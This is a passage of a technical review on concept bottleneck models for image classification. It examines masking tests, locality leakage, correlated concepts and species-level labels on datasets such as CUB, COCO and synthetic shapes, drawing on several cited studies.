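On CUB, Raman and colleagues found almost no difference between hiding a concept's own part and hiding another. The ordinary CBM's scores changed by 0.113 on average in the first case and 0.107 in the second. They describe this as a 4.7% difference, which fits these numbers only if it is relative. In one example, the predicted tail colour didn't change when the tail was hidden, and they conclude that the model predicted it from the head or body. The gap between the two averages is larger on COCO, at 0.049. This is plausible, since a fork is a weaker clue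 to broccoli than a crow's head is to the colour of its wings.

The size of the changes is harder to interpret than the contrast, because a score can change without affecting accuracy. A score that falls from 0.95 to 0.80, for example, is still above the 0.5 threshold, so the prediction stays the same. Raman and colleagues nevertheless read the highest value on photographs, about 0.15, as a 15% loss of accuracy.

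The averages also include concepts that are absent from the image. Most birds lack most of the 112 concepts, and hiding a crow's tail shouldn't raise a "red tail" score of 0.02. An ideal predictor that used only the right part, and scored a concept as absent when that part was hidden, would lower its scores for present concepts from 1 to 0 and keep its scores for absent concepts at 0. If a tenth to a fifth of the concepts were present, its relevant value would be 0.1 to 0.2. The CBM's 0.113 is in that range, so a low relevant value on CUB isn't a failure in itself. However, the CBM's irrelevant value was 0.107, while the ideal predictor's would be 0.

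When a black disc masks part of an image, the network may respond to the disc itself, not to the absence of what it covers, because no photograph in CUB contains such a disc. Comparing relevant with irrelevant masks partly controls for this, since both contain a disc, but a strong general disturbance could still hide a small effect of covering the relevant part. The disc's colour also matters, because a predictor that uses the tail to detect tail colour could score a black disc over it as a black tail.

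Raman and colleagues checked this by filling the region with the average pixel values of the training set instead of black. They then tabulated how much hiding each part changed the scores for every part. If the predictors used the right parts, hiding a part would change its own scores the most. This pattern did not appear with either fill. Hiding the belly changed scores for the back by about 0.10 and scores for the belly by no more than that. The average of thousands of photographs is likely to be a dull grey or brown, so the average fill may hide a grey tail poorly. It would hide a red tail well, though, and the overall results were the same with both fills.

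The masks may also have hidden too little. Each mask stops halfway to the next part's point, so the base of the tail may remain visible, and masks on the head, where the points are close together, are small. A predictor could then predict the right colour from the remaining feathers. Raman and colleagues repeated the test for tail colour and tail shape without the halfway rule, using discs with radii from 1% to 30% of the image width. They looked only at predictions with a confidence of at least 75%, which should fall to around 50% if the model has lost its evidence. Larger discs changed the scores more, but even the largest left the confident predictions mostly in place. Leftover feathers are therefore unlikely to explain the main result, at least for tails.

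Raman and colleagues suggest that training on photographs with hidden parts could encourage this behaviour. Class-level labels make it worse because they reward a high score even when the tail is hidden.

### Locality or insensitivity

ProbCBM has the lowest masking values on CUB, 0.008 and 0.007. Its concept scores hardly change whether the hidden part of the bird is the one the concept refers to or a different one. Judged by the irrelevant value alone, it would seem to come closest to locality of all the models.

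A predictor that outputs 0.5 for every image would get a perfect 0 for leakage, locality intervention and irrelevant masking. Only relevant masking, which hides the concept's region, would show that it ignores the image. So a small change under an irrelevant mask supports locality only if the same model responds clearly to a relevant mask. On CUB, none of the four models does so to any useful degree, and Saralajew and colleagues interpret the small changes as insensitivity to the concept's region.

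The predictor may use the tail even if hiding it barely changes the score. It might have learned to recognise a grey tail both from the tail itself and, separately, from the head of any grey-tailed species. Either part would then be enough to keep the score high when the other is hidden. Hiding everything except the tail would help to distinguish this predictor from one that uses only the head, although such an image would be even further from the training data.

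A concept score may also change very little when much of the evidence is lost. Most concept predictors add up their evidence as an unrestricted number $z$ and then convert it into a probability, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. If hiding the tail cuts $z$ from 8 to 4, half of the evidence is gone, but the score falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. A very confident model will seem less sensitive than a moderately confident one that relies on the tail to the same extent. Measuring changes in $z$ would avoid this problem but would make models with different scales harder to compare.

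These complications affect relevant and irrelevant masks alike, so they don't erase the difference between the two when a predictor depends mainly on the right part. However, because of them, the masking values can't establish how much each part of the image contributes to a score. The most secure conclusion from the CUB results is that the named part rarely has to be visible for the predictor to produce its score.

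### Why leakage and masking disagree

On the shapes, the ordinary CBM has the worst possible leakage, 1.000, but by far the best masking contrast, 0.448. CEM has lower leakage, 0.724, but almost no contrast, 0.025. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs over ordinary CBMs where possible, partly because their leakage is lower, but the masking results on the shapes favor the ordinary CBM.

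The ordinary CBM's relevant value of 0.500 is consistent with a predictor that depends entirely on the right region. Suppose the predictor outputs $p$ for "is square" whenever the shape is replaced by a black patch. If the hidden shape was a square, the score was near 1 and changes by $1-p$. If it was a triangle, the score was near 0 and changes by $p$. The two cases are equally common, so the average change is 0.5, whatever $p$ is. Hiding a different shape changes the score by only 0.052, so by this test the CBM uses the right region.

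Leakage is nevertheless 1.000 because it measures the worst change outside the region, while masking measures one particular change. The two can give very different results. Suppose the evidence for "is square" is $z = 3$, which gives a score of 0.95. Let the rest of the image contain 10,000 pixels with a brightness of 0.5, half of which add to $z$ with a weight of 0.001 while the other half subtract from it with the same weight. Their effects cancel out, so painting them all black leaves the score unchanged. But an optimiser can set the first half to 0 and the second half to 1, which lowers $z$ by 5 and the score to 0.12. Masking would show no dependence on the background, while leakage would be 0.83.

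Ordinary images are unlikely to contain such a pattern. The shapes are independent and the models classify all of them correctly, so replacing a square elsewhere in the image with a triangle doesn't push a score to the wrong side of 0.5. High leakage on this dataset shows that distant pixels can control the score, which matters most if someone has a reason to manipulate the image. It isn't evidence that the predictor normally detects the concept from the wrong shape.

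Raman and colleagues acknowledge that their search can produce images unlike any in the training data, so they also ran it with a penalty on the distance between the altered image and the original. A heavier penalty lowered the leakage, but even under a heavy penalty they found lightly altered images with high leakage, including one with leakage near 1. Slight alterations can therefore move the scores too, though this check doesn't show how common such images are. It also makes the test more like an ordinary adversarial attack, to which most neural networks are vulnerable. Raman and colleagues are surprised that the weakness appears even on such simple data, where leakage was at least 0.4 for every network they trained and tended to rise with depth.

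CEM's scores change for a different reason. Hiding the shape a concept describes changes the score by 0.380, and hiding a different shape changes it by 0.355, so a black patch disturbs the score almost equally wherever it is. Every location in the training images contains a shape, so an empty location is new to the model, and this disrupts CEM's scores but not the ordinary CBM's. This sensitivity is a weakness, but it doesn't show that CEM infers the left shape from the right one, which can't work on these data.

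CEM's lower leakage may partly reflect less extreme scores. No predictor can infer a hidden shape from independent neighbours, so evidence elsewhere in the image can't explain why CEM's figure is 0.380 rather than 0.500. CEM would get 0.380 if it scored present concepts at about 0.88 and absent ones at about 0.12. No alteration to the image could then change the score by more than 0.88. The comparison also favours CEM because the ordinary CBM in the table has seven layers, the depth at which leakage was highest.

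On COCO, ProbCBM's scores change very little under either relevant or irrelevant masking. Raman and colleagues report a larger gap between the two for ProbCBM than for the ordinary CBM, but only the ratio is larger, at 3 to 1 against about 1.5 to 1. The absolute gap is smaller, at 0.016 against 0.049. The case for preferring variants such as ProbCBM for their locality is therefore weak.

Metrics that don't alter the image can miss these differences. Raman and colleagues computed two existing scores for concept impurity, which test how well the model's output for some concepts predicts the true value of others. On the two-object shapes, the oracle impurity score stayed between 0.05 and 0.10 and the niche impurity score between 0.41 and 0.47 for networks of every depth, values that indicate no impurity. The locality leakage of the same networks varied widely, so a model's concepts can be statistically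 separate while distant pixels still change their scores.

### Hiding only the concepts that are present

Averaging over absent concepts dilutes the masking values, so one improvement is to leave them out. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) did this for models that don't use human concept labels. Jeon, Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, to identify the concepts each image shows. They then blacked out a hand-drawn box around the relevant part and measured the percentage of the concept score that remained.

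With the relevant part of the image removed, a label-free CBM kept 87% of its concept score on CUB. VLG-CBM, a variant that learns its concepts with help from an object detector, kept 90%, and the model that Jeon and colleagues designed to link concepts to the right parts of the image kept 79%. On a set of animal photographs from ImageNet, VLG-CBM kept almost 99%.

These percentages are consistent with the named part seldom being necessary. But Jeon and colleagues used no control mask. A model that loses 21% of its score when a box covers the tail might lose just as much when a box covers the leaves, as CEM nearly did on the shapes. The drop to 79% could therefore reflect either better locality or greater sensitivity to black boxes in general.

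Saralajew and colleagues tested only concepts that are present according to the class-level labels. For each concept, they blurred the body part it names and measured how far the score fell. They compared this drop with the drops from two controls, a random mask and a mask on an unrelated part.

They ran the test on a CEM and on a patch-based model they had built to make evidence easy to trace. In the patch-based model, each image feature depends on a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels. The model compares each patch's features with a learned vector for the concept and uses the similarity of the best-matching patch as the concept score. Both models learned from class-level labels.

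| Model | Drop when the named part is blurred | Excess over a random mask | Excess over an unrelated part | Class predictions that change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |
| Patch-based model | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |

For CEM, blurring the named part lowers the score by 0.034, and blurring an unrelated part lowers it by about 0.031 (an inferred figure), so the score hardly depends on which part of the bird is hidden. Raman and colleagues found the same for a CEM on CUB, although they used black masks and also averaged over absent concepts.

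Blurring the part changed CEM's species prediction in 19.4% of the tests, while the concept scores stayed nearly flat, so the scores would do little to explain why the prediction changed. The blur probably affected the prediction through CEM's concept vectors. However, there is no control for the 19.4% figure, so some of those changes may come from blurring any part of the image. The corresponding figure for the patch-based model, 29.1%, is even harder to interpret because Saralajew and colleagues never trained that model's own label layer and obtained its species predictions from a separate classifier.

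The raw drops, 0.437 for the patch-based model and 0.034 for CEM, don't show that the patch-based model is 13 times as sensitive to the right evidence. Its scores are similarities between −1 and 1, so the same drop covers half as much of the scale as it does for CEM's probabilities. Squashing scores into probabilities can also shrink CEM's changes when its scores are close to 1. Only the patch-based model received photographs cropped around the bird, so a blurred tail occupies different shares of the two inputs. The models also have different backbones, and Saralajew and colleagues evaluated 69,228 image-concept pairs for one and 25,994 for the other. The researchers therefore compare each drop only with the controls for the same model.

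Those comparisons still favour the patch-based model. About a third of its drop is specific to the named part (0.153 out of 0.437), against roughly a tenth for CEM. The random mask is the weaker control because it can land on leaves or sky, where it hides nothing that either model relies on, so the contrast of 0.355 mainly shows that the model's evidence is on the bird.

The remaining two thirds are informative because the patch-based model's score is the maximum over all patches. A blur changes only the patches it touches, so the score can fall only if the blur overlaps the best-matching patch. Blurring an unrelated part lowers the score by about 0.284 on average, so the best-matching patch often lies on or next to a part that the concept doesn't name.

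The blurred part is often on the head. Blurring a part of the head lowered the patch-based model's score by 0.755, while blurring a part elsewhere on the body lowered it by only 0.135. Some of this difference may come from the blur, which destroys shapes and patterns more thoroughly than colours and leaves a grey tail fairly grey. But blurring coloured parts of the head also had a large effect. The patch-based model's scores therefore do respond to local evidence, but for a concept such as "grey tail" that evidence often lies outside the tail.

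## How do correlated concepts let a predictor read one concept off another?

In the masking tests on CUB, the scores for a bird's tail barely changed when researchers hid the tail. A concept predictor can infer the tail's features from other parts of the bird. For example, a bird with a grey tail often has a grey back, so the predictor can usually get "grey tail" right by looking at the back. In experiments that controlled which concepts appeared together, networks read one concept off another when the two almost always coincided, and did so much less when they often appeared apart.

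### Why training on concept labels allows it

The concept loss depends only on how a score compares with its label. If grey tails and grey backs coincide in every training photograph, a predictor that looks at the tail and one that looks at the back can produce the same scores and therefore the same loss, so nothing in the training favours the tail. The cue can also lie outside the bird. *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez, 2026) gives the example of wings that always appear against a blue background. A detector may use the background as evidence for "wings" even if it learns from concept labels alone, so independent and sequential training don't prevent the problem.

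Photographs in which the two cues disagree can push training towards the right cue, depending on how many there are and how hard that cue is to use. Suppose the tail and the back match in 950 of 1,000 photographs. A predictor that uses only the back gets the other 50 wrong. If every tail is plainly visible, a predictor that uses the tail gets none wrong, so those 50 photographs push training towards the tail. But tails are small and often hidden. If a predictor limited to the tail would misjudge 80 photographs, the back is the better cue on this dataset, and using both is probably better still. Training favours whatever mixture of cues best predicts the labels, whether or not a person would consider those cues relevant.

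### A bound on the error of a borrowed concept

Raman and colleagues tried to work out how accurate a predictor can be if it never looks for the concept itself. Suppose it already knows some concepts with certainty and has to guess concept $j$ from them. A fact about a known concept, such as "the back is grey", is a useful clue if it nearly settles the value of $j$. Their Theorem 6.1 describes the clues with three numbers:

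- $s$ is the number of clues.
- $\beta$ is the minimum share of images in which each clue holds.
- $\alpha$ is the maximum share of those images in which the clue points to the wrong value of $j$.

According to the theorem, there is a predictor that uses only the known concepts and has an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.5$, three clues give a bound of $0.05 + 0.125 = 0.175$, and six clues give about $0.066$. Further clues shrink only the second term, so the bound never falls below $\alpha$.

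The proof constructs the predictor, which checks the clues in a fixed order and outputs the value indicated by the first one that holds. If no clue holds, it outputs "absent". The term $\alpha$ accounts for the images in which the clue it uses indicates the wrong value, and $(1-\beta)^s$ accounts for those in which no clue holds.

Raman and colleagues get the second term by multiplying the probabilities that the individual clues fail, which is valid only if the clues are independent. They also assume that a clue is equally reliable whether or not the earlier clues failed. The theorem states neither assumption, and it is false without them. For example, suppose six clues are all present in half of the images and all absent in the other half, and the concept is present in 95% of the first half and 50% of the second. The six clues then give no more information than one, and the best possible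 guess is wrong in $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 27.5\%$ of images, not 6.6%. The colours of a bird's back, wings and tail are similarly correlated.

Independence also makes the result less interesting, because a predictor could meet the same bound by giving the same answer for every image, without using any clues. With the numbers above, any two independent clues both hold in at least a quarter of the images. One can't reliably indicate "present" while the other reliably indicates "absent", because one would be wrong whenever both held. All the clues must therefore indicate the same value, and with six clues the concept has that value in at least 93.4% of images.

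A simpler case needs none of these assumptions. If the labels for grey back and grey tail match in 95% of images, a tail predictor that outputs the back's label is wrong in only 5%. Either way, the argument shows only that an accurate predictor of this kind exists, not that training will produce it rather than one that uses the tail.

### Raising the correlation between two shapes

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, tested what networks learn in practice from correlated concepts. They generated scenes with two to four solid objects drawn from six shapes, with the presence of each shape as a concept. In each training set they fixed the correlation between two shapes, a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles), at a value from 0 to 1. At a correlation of 1, the two shapes are always both present or both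 absent. At 0.9, this holds in about 95% of scenes if each shape is present in half of them. They then tested every network on scenes in which the shapes were uncorrelated.

With all 10,000 images, the networks recognised the torus well at every correlation. Their accuracy on the icosphere dropped only once the correlation reached about 0.9. At somewhat lower correlations, predicting the icosphere from the torus would already have given a low error on the training scenes, but the networks still learned to recognise the icosphere itself. With less training data, the drop came at lower correlations. Heidemann and colleagues attribute this partly to having fewer scenes with only one of the two shapes.

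They also trained networks on each of the fifteen possible pairs at a correlation of 1. The table gives the accuracy on uncorrelated scenes for six of these pairs.

| Pair that always appeared together | Accuracy on the first | Accuracy on the second |
|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| Torus and cube | 100.0% | 44.0% |
| Cone and cylinder | 98.5% | 44.5% |
| Sphere and cube | 78.4% | 66.1% |
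| Torus and cone | 77.5% | 67.2% |
| Sphere and icosphere | 72.5% | 72.0% |

In six of the fifteen pairs, accuracy on one shape fell to between 43% and 47%, which is close to what pure copying would produce. If scenes with two, three and four different shapes are equally common, any two given shapes are both present or both absent in about 44% of them. These networks apparently reported an icosphere whenever they found a torus. In pairs such as the sphere and the cube, both accuracies fell part of the way, which suggests that the networks relied on both shapes.

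Heidemann and colleagues suspect that the torus and the cone usually win because their features are distinctive and easy to learn. The correlation also affected shapes outside the pair. When the cube always appeared with the torus, accuracy on the cylinder fell to 77.2%, probably because cubes and cylinders share visual features that the network no longer learned. Training a separate network for each concept raised the cylinder's accuracy by 21 points but left the cube's accuracy about as low as before.

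Giving more weight to scenes with only one of the two shapes reduced the copying. At a correlation of 0.94, it raised accuracy on the icosphere from 71.9% to 80.6%. It can't help at a correlation of 1, where there are no such scenes. Heidemann and colleagues tried it only on data with a single correlated pair.

The threshold of 0.9 is specific to these shapes and this amount of data. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) studied probes, which are small classifiers that look for a concept in a trained network's internal activations. The probes recovered concepts consistently when the correlation between concepts was 0.5 or lower, and less well when it was higher. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that probes often classify a concept accurately while relying heavily on features that accompany the concept but aren't part of it.

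### Finding borrowed concepts in photographs

Ordinary test images have the same correlations as the training images, so they can hide the copying. Heidemann and colleagues showed this with a network trained on half of their scenes at a correlation of 0.89. Its accuracy on the icosphere looked normal on scenes with the same correlation but was poor on uncorrelated ones. When they deleted the icosphere from the scene, the network often still predicted that it was there.

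Another of their checks, which needs no edited images, takes a pair of concepts and compares accuracy on images where both are present or both absent with accuracy on images where only one is present. On CUB, 119 of the pairs they could test had a correlation above 0.6. The most strongly correlated include a blue forehead with a blue crown, and yellow underparts with a yellow belly. For correlated pairs, accuracy was lower on images with only one of the two concepts, and the gap was largest for the strongest correlations. For concepts that rarely appear together, such as two different bill lengths, accuracy was higher on images with only one, as one would expect if the predictors had learned that one excludes the other.

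The check works only if there are enough exceptions. In a set of German traffic signs, Heidemann and colleagues could test only 18 of 903 pairs. For one of these pairs, the digits 1 and 2, they also erased each digit from some images. Erasing the 1 barely changed either digit's score, while erasing the 2 changed both. The comparison of accuracies had instead made "2" appear to be the less reliable concept, so a check on pairs can miss more complicated dependencies.

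Agreement between separately trained networks is even less informative about borrowing. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez combined the concept predictor of one CBM with the label predictor of another. On CUB, this lowered species accuracy by only about half a percentage point for ordinary jointly trained CBMs, and they concluded that the parts are almost freely interchangeable. However, networks trained on the same photographs can all learn to use the same wrong cue, in which case swapping their parts would make little difference.

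### Cards that appear together

In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), Furby and colleagues followed up their suspicion about CUB's labels by testing CBMs on images whose labels they controlled. Each dataset has 10,000 images of three playing cards on a random background. The concepts are the cards, and the label is the type of poker hand, such as a pair or a flush.

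In the "random" version, any three of the 52 cards can appear together. The "poker" version has equal numbers of each type of hand, so some cards appear together more often than others. The "class-level" version has only six different hands, one for each type, made from 11 cards. In all three, a card has the label "present" only if it is visible, so inaccurate labels can't explain any differences.

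For each concept, Furby and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to measure how much of the relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. If relevance did not depend on the concept, the correct card would get about a third. It got 30% to 40% in a network trained without concept labels. In the random and poker versions, most concepts had 70% to 80% of their positive relevance on the correct card. In the class-level version, most had far less, even though its concept predictors were the most accurate, at 99.99% compared with 99.93% and 99.91% for the other two.

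Some of these failures were unavoidable. The two and the four of hearts appear only in the straight flush, so a network can't learn from the labels which card is which. The same is true of the six and the nine of diamonds. But each of the other seven cards appears in a different set of hands, so no other single card matches its label in every image. Of these seven, only the four of clubs and the four of spades clearly had their relevance in the right place. The five of clubs also scored highly, but other concepts' maps highlighted the same card. Labels that distinguish two concepts in principle may therefore not be enough. With only six hands, a network can recognise the whole hand from whichever cards are easiest to identify and infer the other cards.

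Relevance propagation tends to produce similar maps for different concepts, but that can't easily explain the contrast here, because the method distinguished the cards well in the random and poker versions, on networks of the same design.

The results were weaker on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays. Furby and colleagues used 13 observations as concepts, such as an enlarged heart or a pacemaker, and compared the maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. At best, on average, just under 40% of a concept's positive relevance fell inside the outline. The maps for different concepts were distinct, but when Furby and colleagues used class-level labels, with a single combination of three, four or five observations, the maps for all of those observations highlighted similar areas.

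Correlated observations may have contributed to the low figure on the original x-rays, but they aren't the only possible cause. A program had extracted the training labels from written reports, and Furby and colleagues counted uncertain observations as present. Their CBMs also predicted only about 75% of the concept values correctly. The outlines vary in size, so 40% inside an outline isn't directly comparable with 40% on one of three cards.

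### Adding combinations and testing new ones

Raman and colleagues varied the training data by keeping only images with a subset of the concept combinations, from 25% to 100% of them. They then measured locality intervention, which is the largest difference in a concept's score between images with the same true value for that concept. Locality intervention fell as the number of combinations rose. With half of the combinations, it fell to 0.06 on synthetic images with eight shapes and to 0.14 on CUB and COCO.

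This is less direct evidence about correlation than it seems, because discarding combinations also discards images, so the networks trained on fewer combinations had less training data. On the synthetic images, a random half of the 256 possible combinations leaves the shapes at any two locations almost uncorrelated, so adding the other half can't help much by weakening pairwise correlations. On CUB, class-level labels give each species a single combination, so removing half of the combinations removes about half of the species. The metric therefore partly measures how well the network handles species it wasn't trained on.

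*What You See Is What You Certify* (Ngo, Nguyen Duc and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on familiar parts in new combinations. It used FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds with 50 classes. Each class is a fixed combination of five parts, and the available variants of these parts allow 2,592 combinations. The networks trained on 40 classes and then had to identify the parts of birds from the other 10, whose part variants had all appeared in training.

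A jointly trained CBM identified each type of part with 94% to 99% accuracy in familiar classes. In new classes, its accuracy fell to 81% for wings, 77% for eyes, 72% for beaks and 26% for tails. To test whether it was inferring one part from another, Ngo and colleagues selected images in which one part differed from the variant that usually accompanied another part, such as the beak. They compared how often the model predicted the usual variant with the other part visible and with it hidden. Averaged over all pairs of parts, this mistake was 5.5 percentage points more common when the other part was visible. For a model that predicts each part from its own crop, the difference was about zero.

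This copying is probably only one reason for the errors. Of the CBM's wrong answers, 75% were variants that usually accompanied another of the bird's parts, but 60% would be expected from the variants' frequencies alone. The pattern was much clearer on photographs of traffic signs. When a jointly trained CBM misread the pictogram on an unfamiliar type of sign, 84% of its answers were pictograms that had appeared with the same frame in training, compared with an expected 18%.

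Ngo and colleagues also added variety to the FunnyBirds training images by replacing parts with ones cut from birds of other classes. They looked up the reported parts in a correct list of all 50 classes and counted how often a matching class was the wrong one. Swapping parts lowered this error rate from 93% to 71% on the new classes, which is still far too high. One remaining problem is that many FunnyBirds images lack some parts that the CBM's training labels still listed, so training rewarded guessing.

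The difficulty extends beyond CBMs. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) describes handling new combinations of known concepts as a key open challenge for vision networks, and studies it by training more than 5,000 models.

The label predictor can avoid a false correlation even when the concept predictor doesn't. In an experiment in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), all the odd digits in the training images were green, and at test time all the even digits were green instead. Every model learned the false link between colour and parity. One design removed this link from its second stage and predicted parity with about 90% accuracy when the researchers supplied the correct digits, but its own concept scores remained unreliable.

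*Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024) found that interventions work better when concepts are more strongly correlated, perhaps because a corrected concept also carries information about the others. This benefit holds only if new images have the same correlations.

### How far varied combinations help

Raman and colleagues recommend large datasets with diverse combinations of concepts, and the controlled experiments support this. When cards or shapes often appeared apart, the networks mostly learned to recognise each one. The concepts don't seem to need to be perfectly independent, since the poker version of the card images gave about the same results as the random version.

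Even with varied training images, a concept's score can still depend on regions other than the concept's own. Locality leakage was high in every convolutional network that Raman and colleagues trained on synthetic images, although the shapes in those images are independent.

The concept loss helps explain this result too. When concepts are independent, using other regions doesn't lower the loss, but the loss penalises using them only if that makes the scores worse on the training images. Varied combinations therefore make copying less likely on images like those in the training set, but the score may still change when someone alters the background in an unfamiliar way.

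Varied combinations of concepts are also hard to obtain for real objects. A set of 112 yes-or-no concepts has far too many combinations to photograph, and most don't exist in nature. A dataset could still include exceptions to the most strongly correlated pairs, such as birds with a grey back and a brown tail. But with class-level labels, CUB has at most 200 combinations, one for each species, and more photographs of the same species add none.

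## How do species-wide labels and whole-image features turn concept predictors into species recognisers?

Class-level labels give every image of a species the same 112 concept values, so a predictor that recognises a crow can output the crow's values, including the colour of a tail that is outside the picture. The concept scores of standard models closely match these values, even where the photograph shows something else. Most networks can easily score concepts this way because their features can draw on the whole image. But when Saralajew and colleagues limited a predictor to small patches, it still used the bird's head to score concepts for the body, wings and tail.

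### Looking up concepts from the species

Suppose a concept predictor recognises the species correctly in a share $p$ of photographs and then outputs that species' list. In those photographs it gets every concept right. In the rest it outputs another species' list, which may still match the correct one on many concepts. If the two lists agree on an average share $q$ of the concepts, then

$$\text{concept accuracy} = p + (1-p)\,q$$

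The independently trained CBM of Koh and colleagues named the species correctly in 76% of photographs. With $p = 0.76$ and an illustrative $q = 0.9$, a pure lookup would get 97.6% of the concepts right. The CBM got 96.6% right, which a lookup would match with a $q$ of about 0.86. That value is assumed rather than measured, but it is plausible. If every species had a random tenth of the concepts, any two species would agree on $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of them on average, and species that a model confuses probably have more in common than that. A predictor that detects no individual concepts might therefore reach a concept accuracy of 96.6%, as could one that detects all of them with few mistakes.

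On CUB, the full list of class-level concept values also identifies the species. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that replacing every concept score with its class-level value reduces the species error to 0%. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease photographs, correcting every concept still leaves an error of around 29%.

Training on class-level labels directly rewards recognising the species. Let $T_{yj}$ be 1 if the list for species $y$ includes concept $j$, and 0 otherwise. Because the label for $j$ depends only on the species, the score that minimises the expected concept loss for an image $x$ is

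$$P(c_j = 1 \mid x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, T_{yj}$$

The best score for a concept is the total probability of all the species that have it. Suppose only a bird's head is visible, and it suggests one grey-tailed species with probability 0.7, another grey-tailed species with probability 0.2 and a brown-tailed one with probability 0.1. The best score for "grey tail" is then 0.9, which is higher than the probability of any single species. This helps explain how concept accuracy can be so much higher than species accuracy.

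Anything that helps to identify the bird, such as its bill or the reeds it is standing in, can improve the score under this formula. A grey tail can too, since it is a clue to the species, but the formula gives it no special role. If the labels accurately described each photograph, a clearly visible tail would be enough on its own to determine the label.

Recognising the species may also be easier than detecting the concepts. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) compared how well networks learn CUB's concepts and its species, using a measure that adjusts for how common each one is, and found the concepts much harder to learn. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because they predicted the concepts with linear classifiers on features from a general-purpose network but took the species results from the model they were explaining.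 Still, if a crow is easier for a network to recognise than the colour of its underparts, the network can lower the concept loss more easily by recognising the species and looking up its concepts.

### Scores that follow the list

Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. According to *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, models trained on class-level labels predict black underparts even for the birds with white ones. If a user intervenes to correct the colour to white, the model may no longer name the species correctly. Intervening helps the model classify these birds only when it changes the colour to black, which is wrong for the bird pictured.

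Hidden parts cause a similar problem. In another experiment in the paper, the researchers took photographs for which a CBM had predicted every concept correctly and set the concepts of hidden parts to 0. The species error rose to more than seven times its original level. The label predictor had learned from complete lists of concepts, so a list without the hidden parts' concepts can resemble another species' list.

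The mismatch between the two kinds of label gives an idea of how common this is. The workers' answers match only about 82% of the class-level labels. The ordinary CBM and the CEM that Saralajew and colleagues trained on class-level labels both score about 95% on those labels and match the workers' answers in about 81% of pairs.

These figures imply that in the 18% of pairs where the labels conflict, both models match the class-level label in a share $r$ of about 88%. A yes-or-no prediction must match exactly one of two conflicting labels, so a model's accuracy against the class-level labels exceeds its accuracy against the workers' answers by $0.18\,(2r - 1)$, which can be solved for $r$.

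Not all of these cases are lookups, because the species list is sometimes right about the photograph when the worker is wrong. The same models trained on the workers' answers can't predict a worker's random mistakes either, and they match the species list in about 61% of conflicts. The difference between 61% and 88% is therefore a better guide to the effect of class-level labels than the 88% alone.

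The scores also resemble the lists as a whole. The CEM's predictions differ from the list for the bird's species in about six of the 112 concepts on average, compared with about 20 for a worker's answers. Saralajew and colleagues compared the CEM's rounded scores with all 200 lists. The nearest list differed in only 3.9 concepts on average, and in 70.5% of photographs it belonged to the correct species.

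The CEM isn't just picking one species and looking up its list, because its output would then always match some list exactly. It may be dividing probability between similar species, as it should under the formula above, or responding partly to what the photograph shows. But its output is much closer to a species description than to what a person reported seeing.

### What the concepts alone reveal about the species

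Saralajew and colleagues tested how accurately one could name a species from the recorded concepts by training classifiers on the workers' answers without the images. The best, a small neural network, named the species correctly in 37.5% of the test cases. Logistic regression and boosted decision trees did slightly worse, so the choice of classifier matters little. The CBM and the CEM trained on class-level labels named 73% and 77% of the species correctly.

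Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a reference band rather than a ceiling, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that a model used the wrong evidence. They give two reasons. The answers contain mistakes, which lead a classifier to identify fewer species correctly than it could from the true concepts. Yes-or-no answers also leave out detail, such as the shade of a grey tail, that an image model can get from the tail itself.

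A network may also correct some of the noise. It learns from thousands of workers' answers, so its score for "red belly" can approximate how often workers would call this belly red. That average is more informative about the bird than any one worker's answer. The small training set, with about 24 photographs per species, may lower the reference further. Leaving out uncertain answers doesn't raise it, and keeping only the "definitely" answers lowers it considerably because so much information is lost.

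An accuracy above 37% therefore raises the question of where the extra information comes from, but doesn't prove that it comes from the wrong place. For the CEM, this is partly explained by the label predictor's ability to bypass the scores. But the scores also carry far more species information than the workers' answers. When Saralajew and colleagues gave a linear classifier only the scores of the class-level CBM, it identified 69.0% of the species correctly.

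Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 lowered this only to 68.5%, so almost all the information about the species is in which concepts the model marks as present, not in the exact scores. Researchers often use yes-or-no scores to prevent leakage, but they would prevent very little of it here.

Labels for each photograph don't fully remove the extra information either. When the CBM learned from the workers' answers, a linear classifier could still name 57.2% of the species from its scores, or 52.1% after rounding. These labels no longer repeat a species-wide list, but the species is still a good predictor of what a worker wrote. This CBM was also trained jointly, so the species-classification loss could put species information into its scores directly.

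### Shrinking the patch

Saralajew and colleagues then varied how much of the image each feature could depend on. In ResNet50, a standard image network, each feature can depend on most or all of the image. In a BagNet, each feature depends only on a square patch, here 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. The largest patch covers about 2% of the image.

The 33-pixel version is the patch-based model from their occlusion test, and the others differ from it only in the network that supplies the features. The models learned only from class-level concept labels, without the label loss. The researchers then froze the scores and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict the species from them alone. The probe's accuracy therefore measures how much information about the species the scores contain.

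The table gives averages over three training runs. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that an image with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 50% is chance.

| Features | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Species accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, whole image | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
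| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 74.0% | 15.9% |
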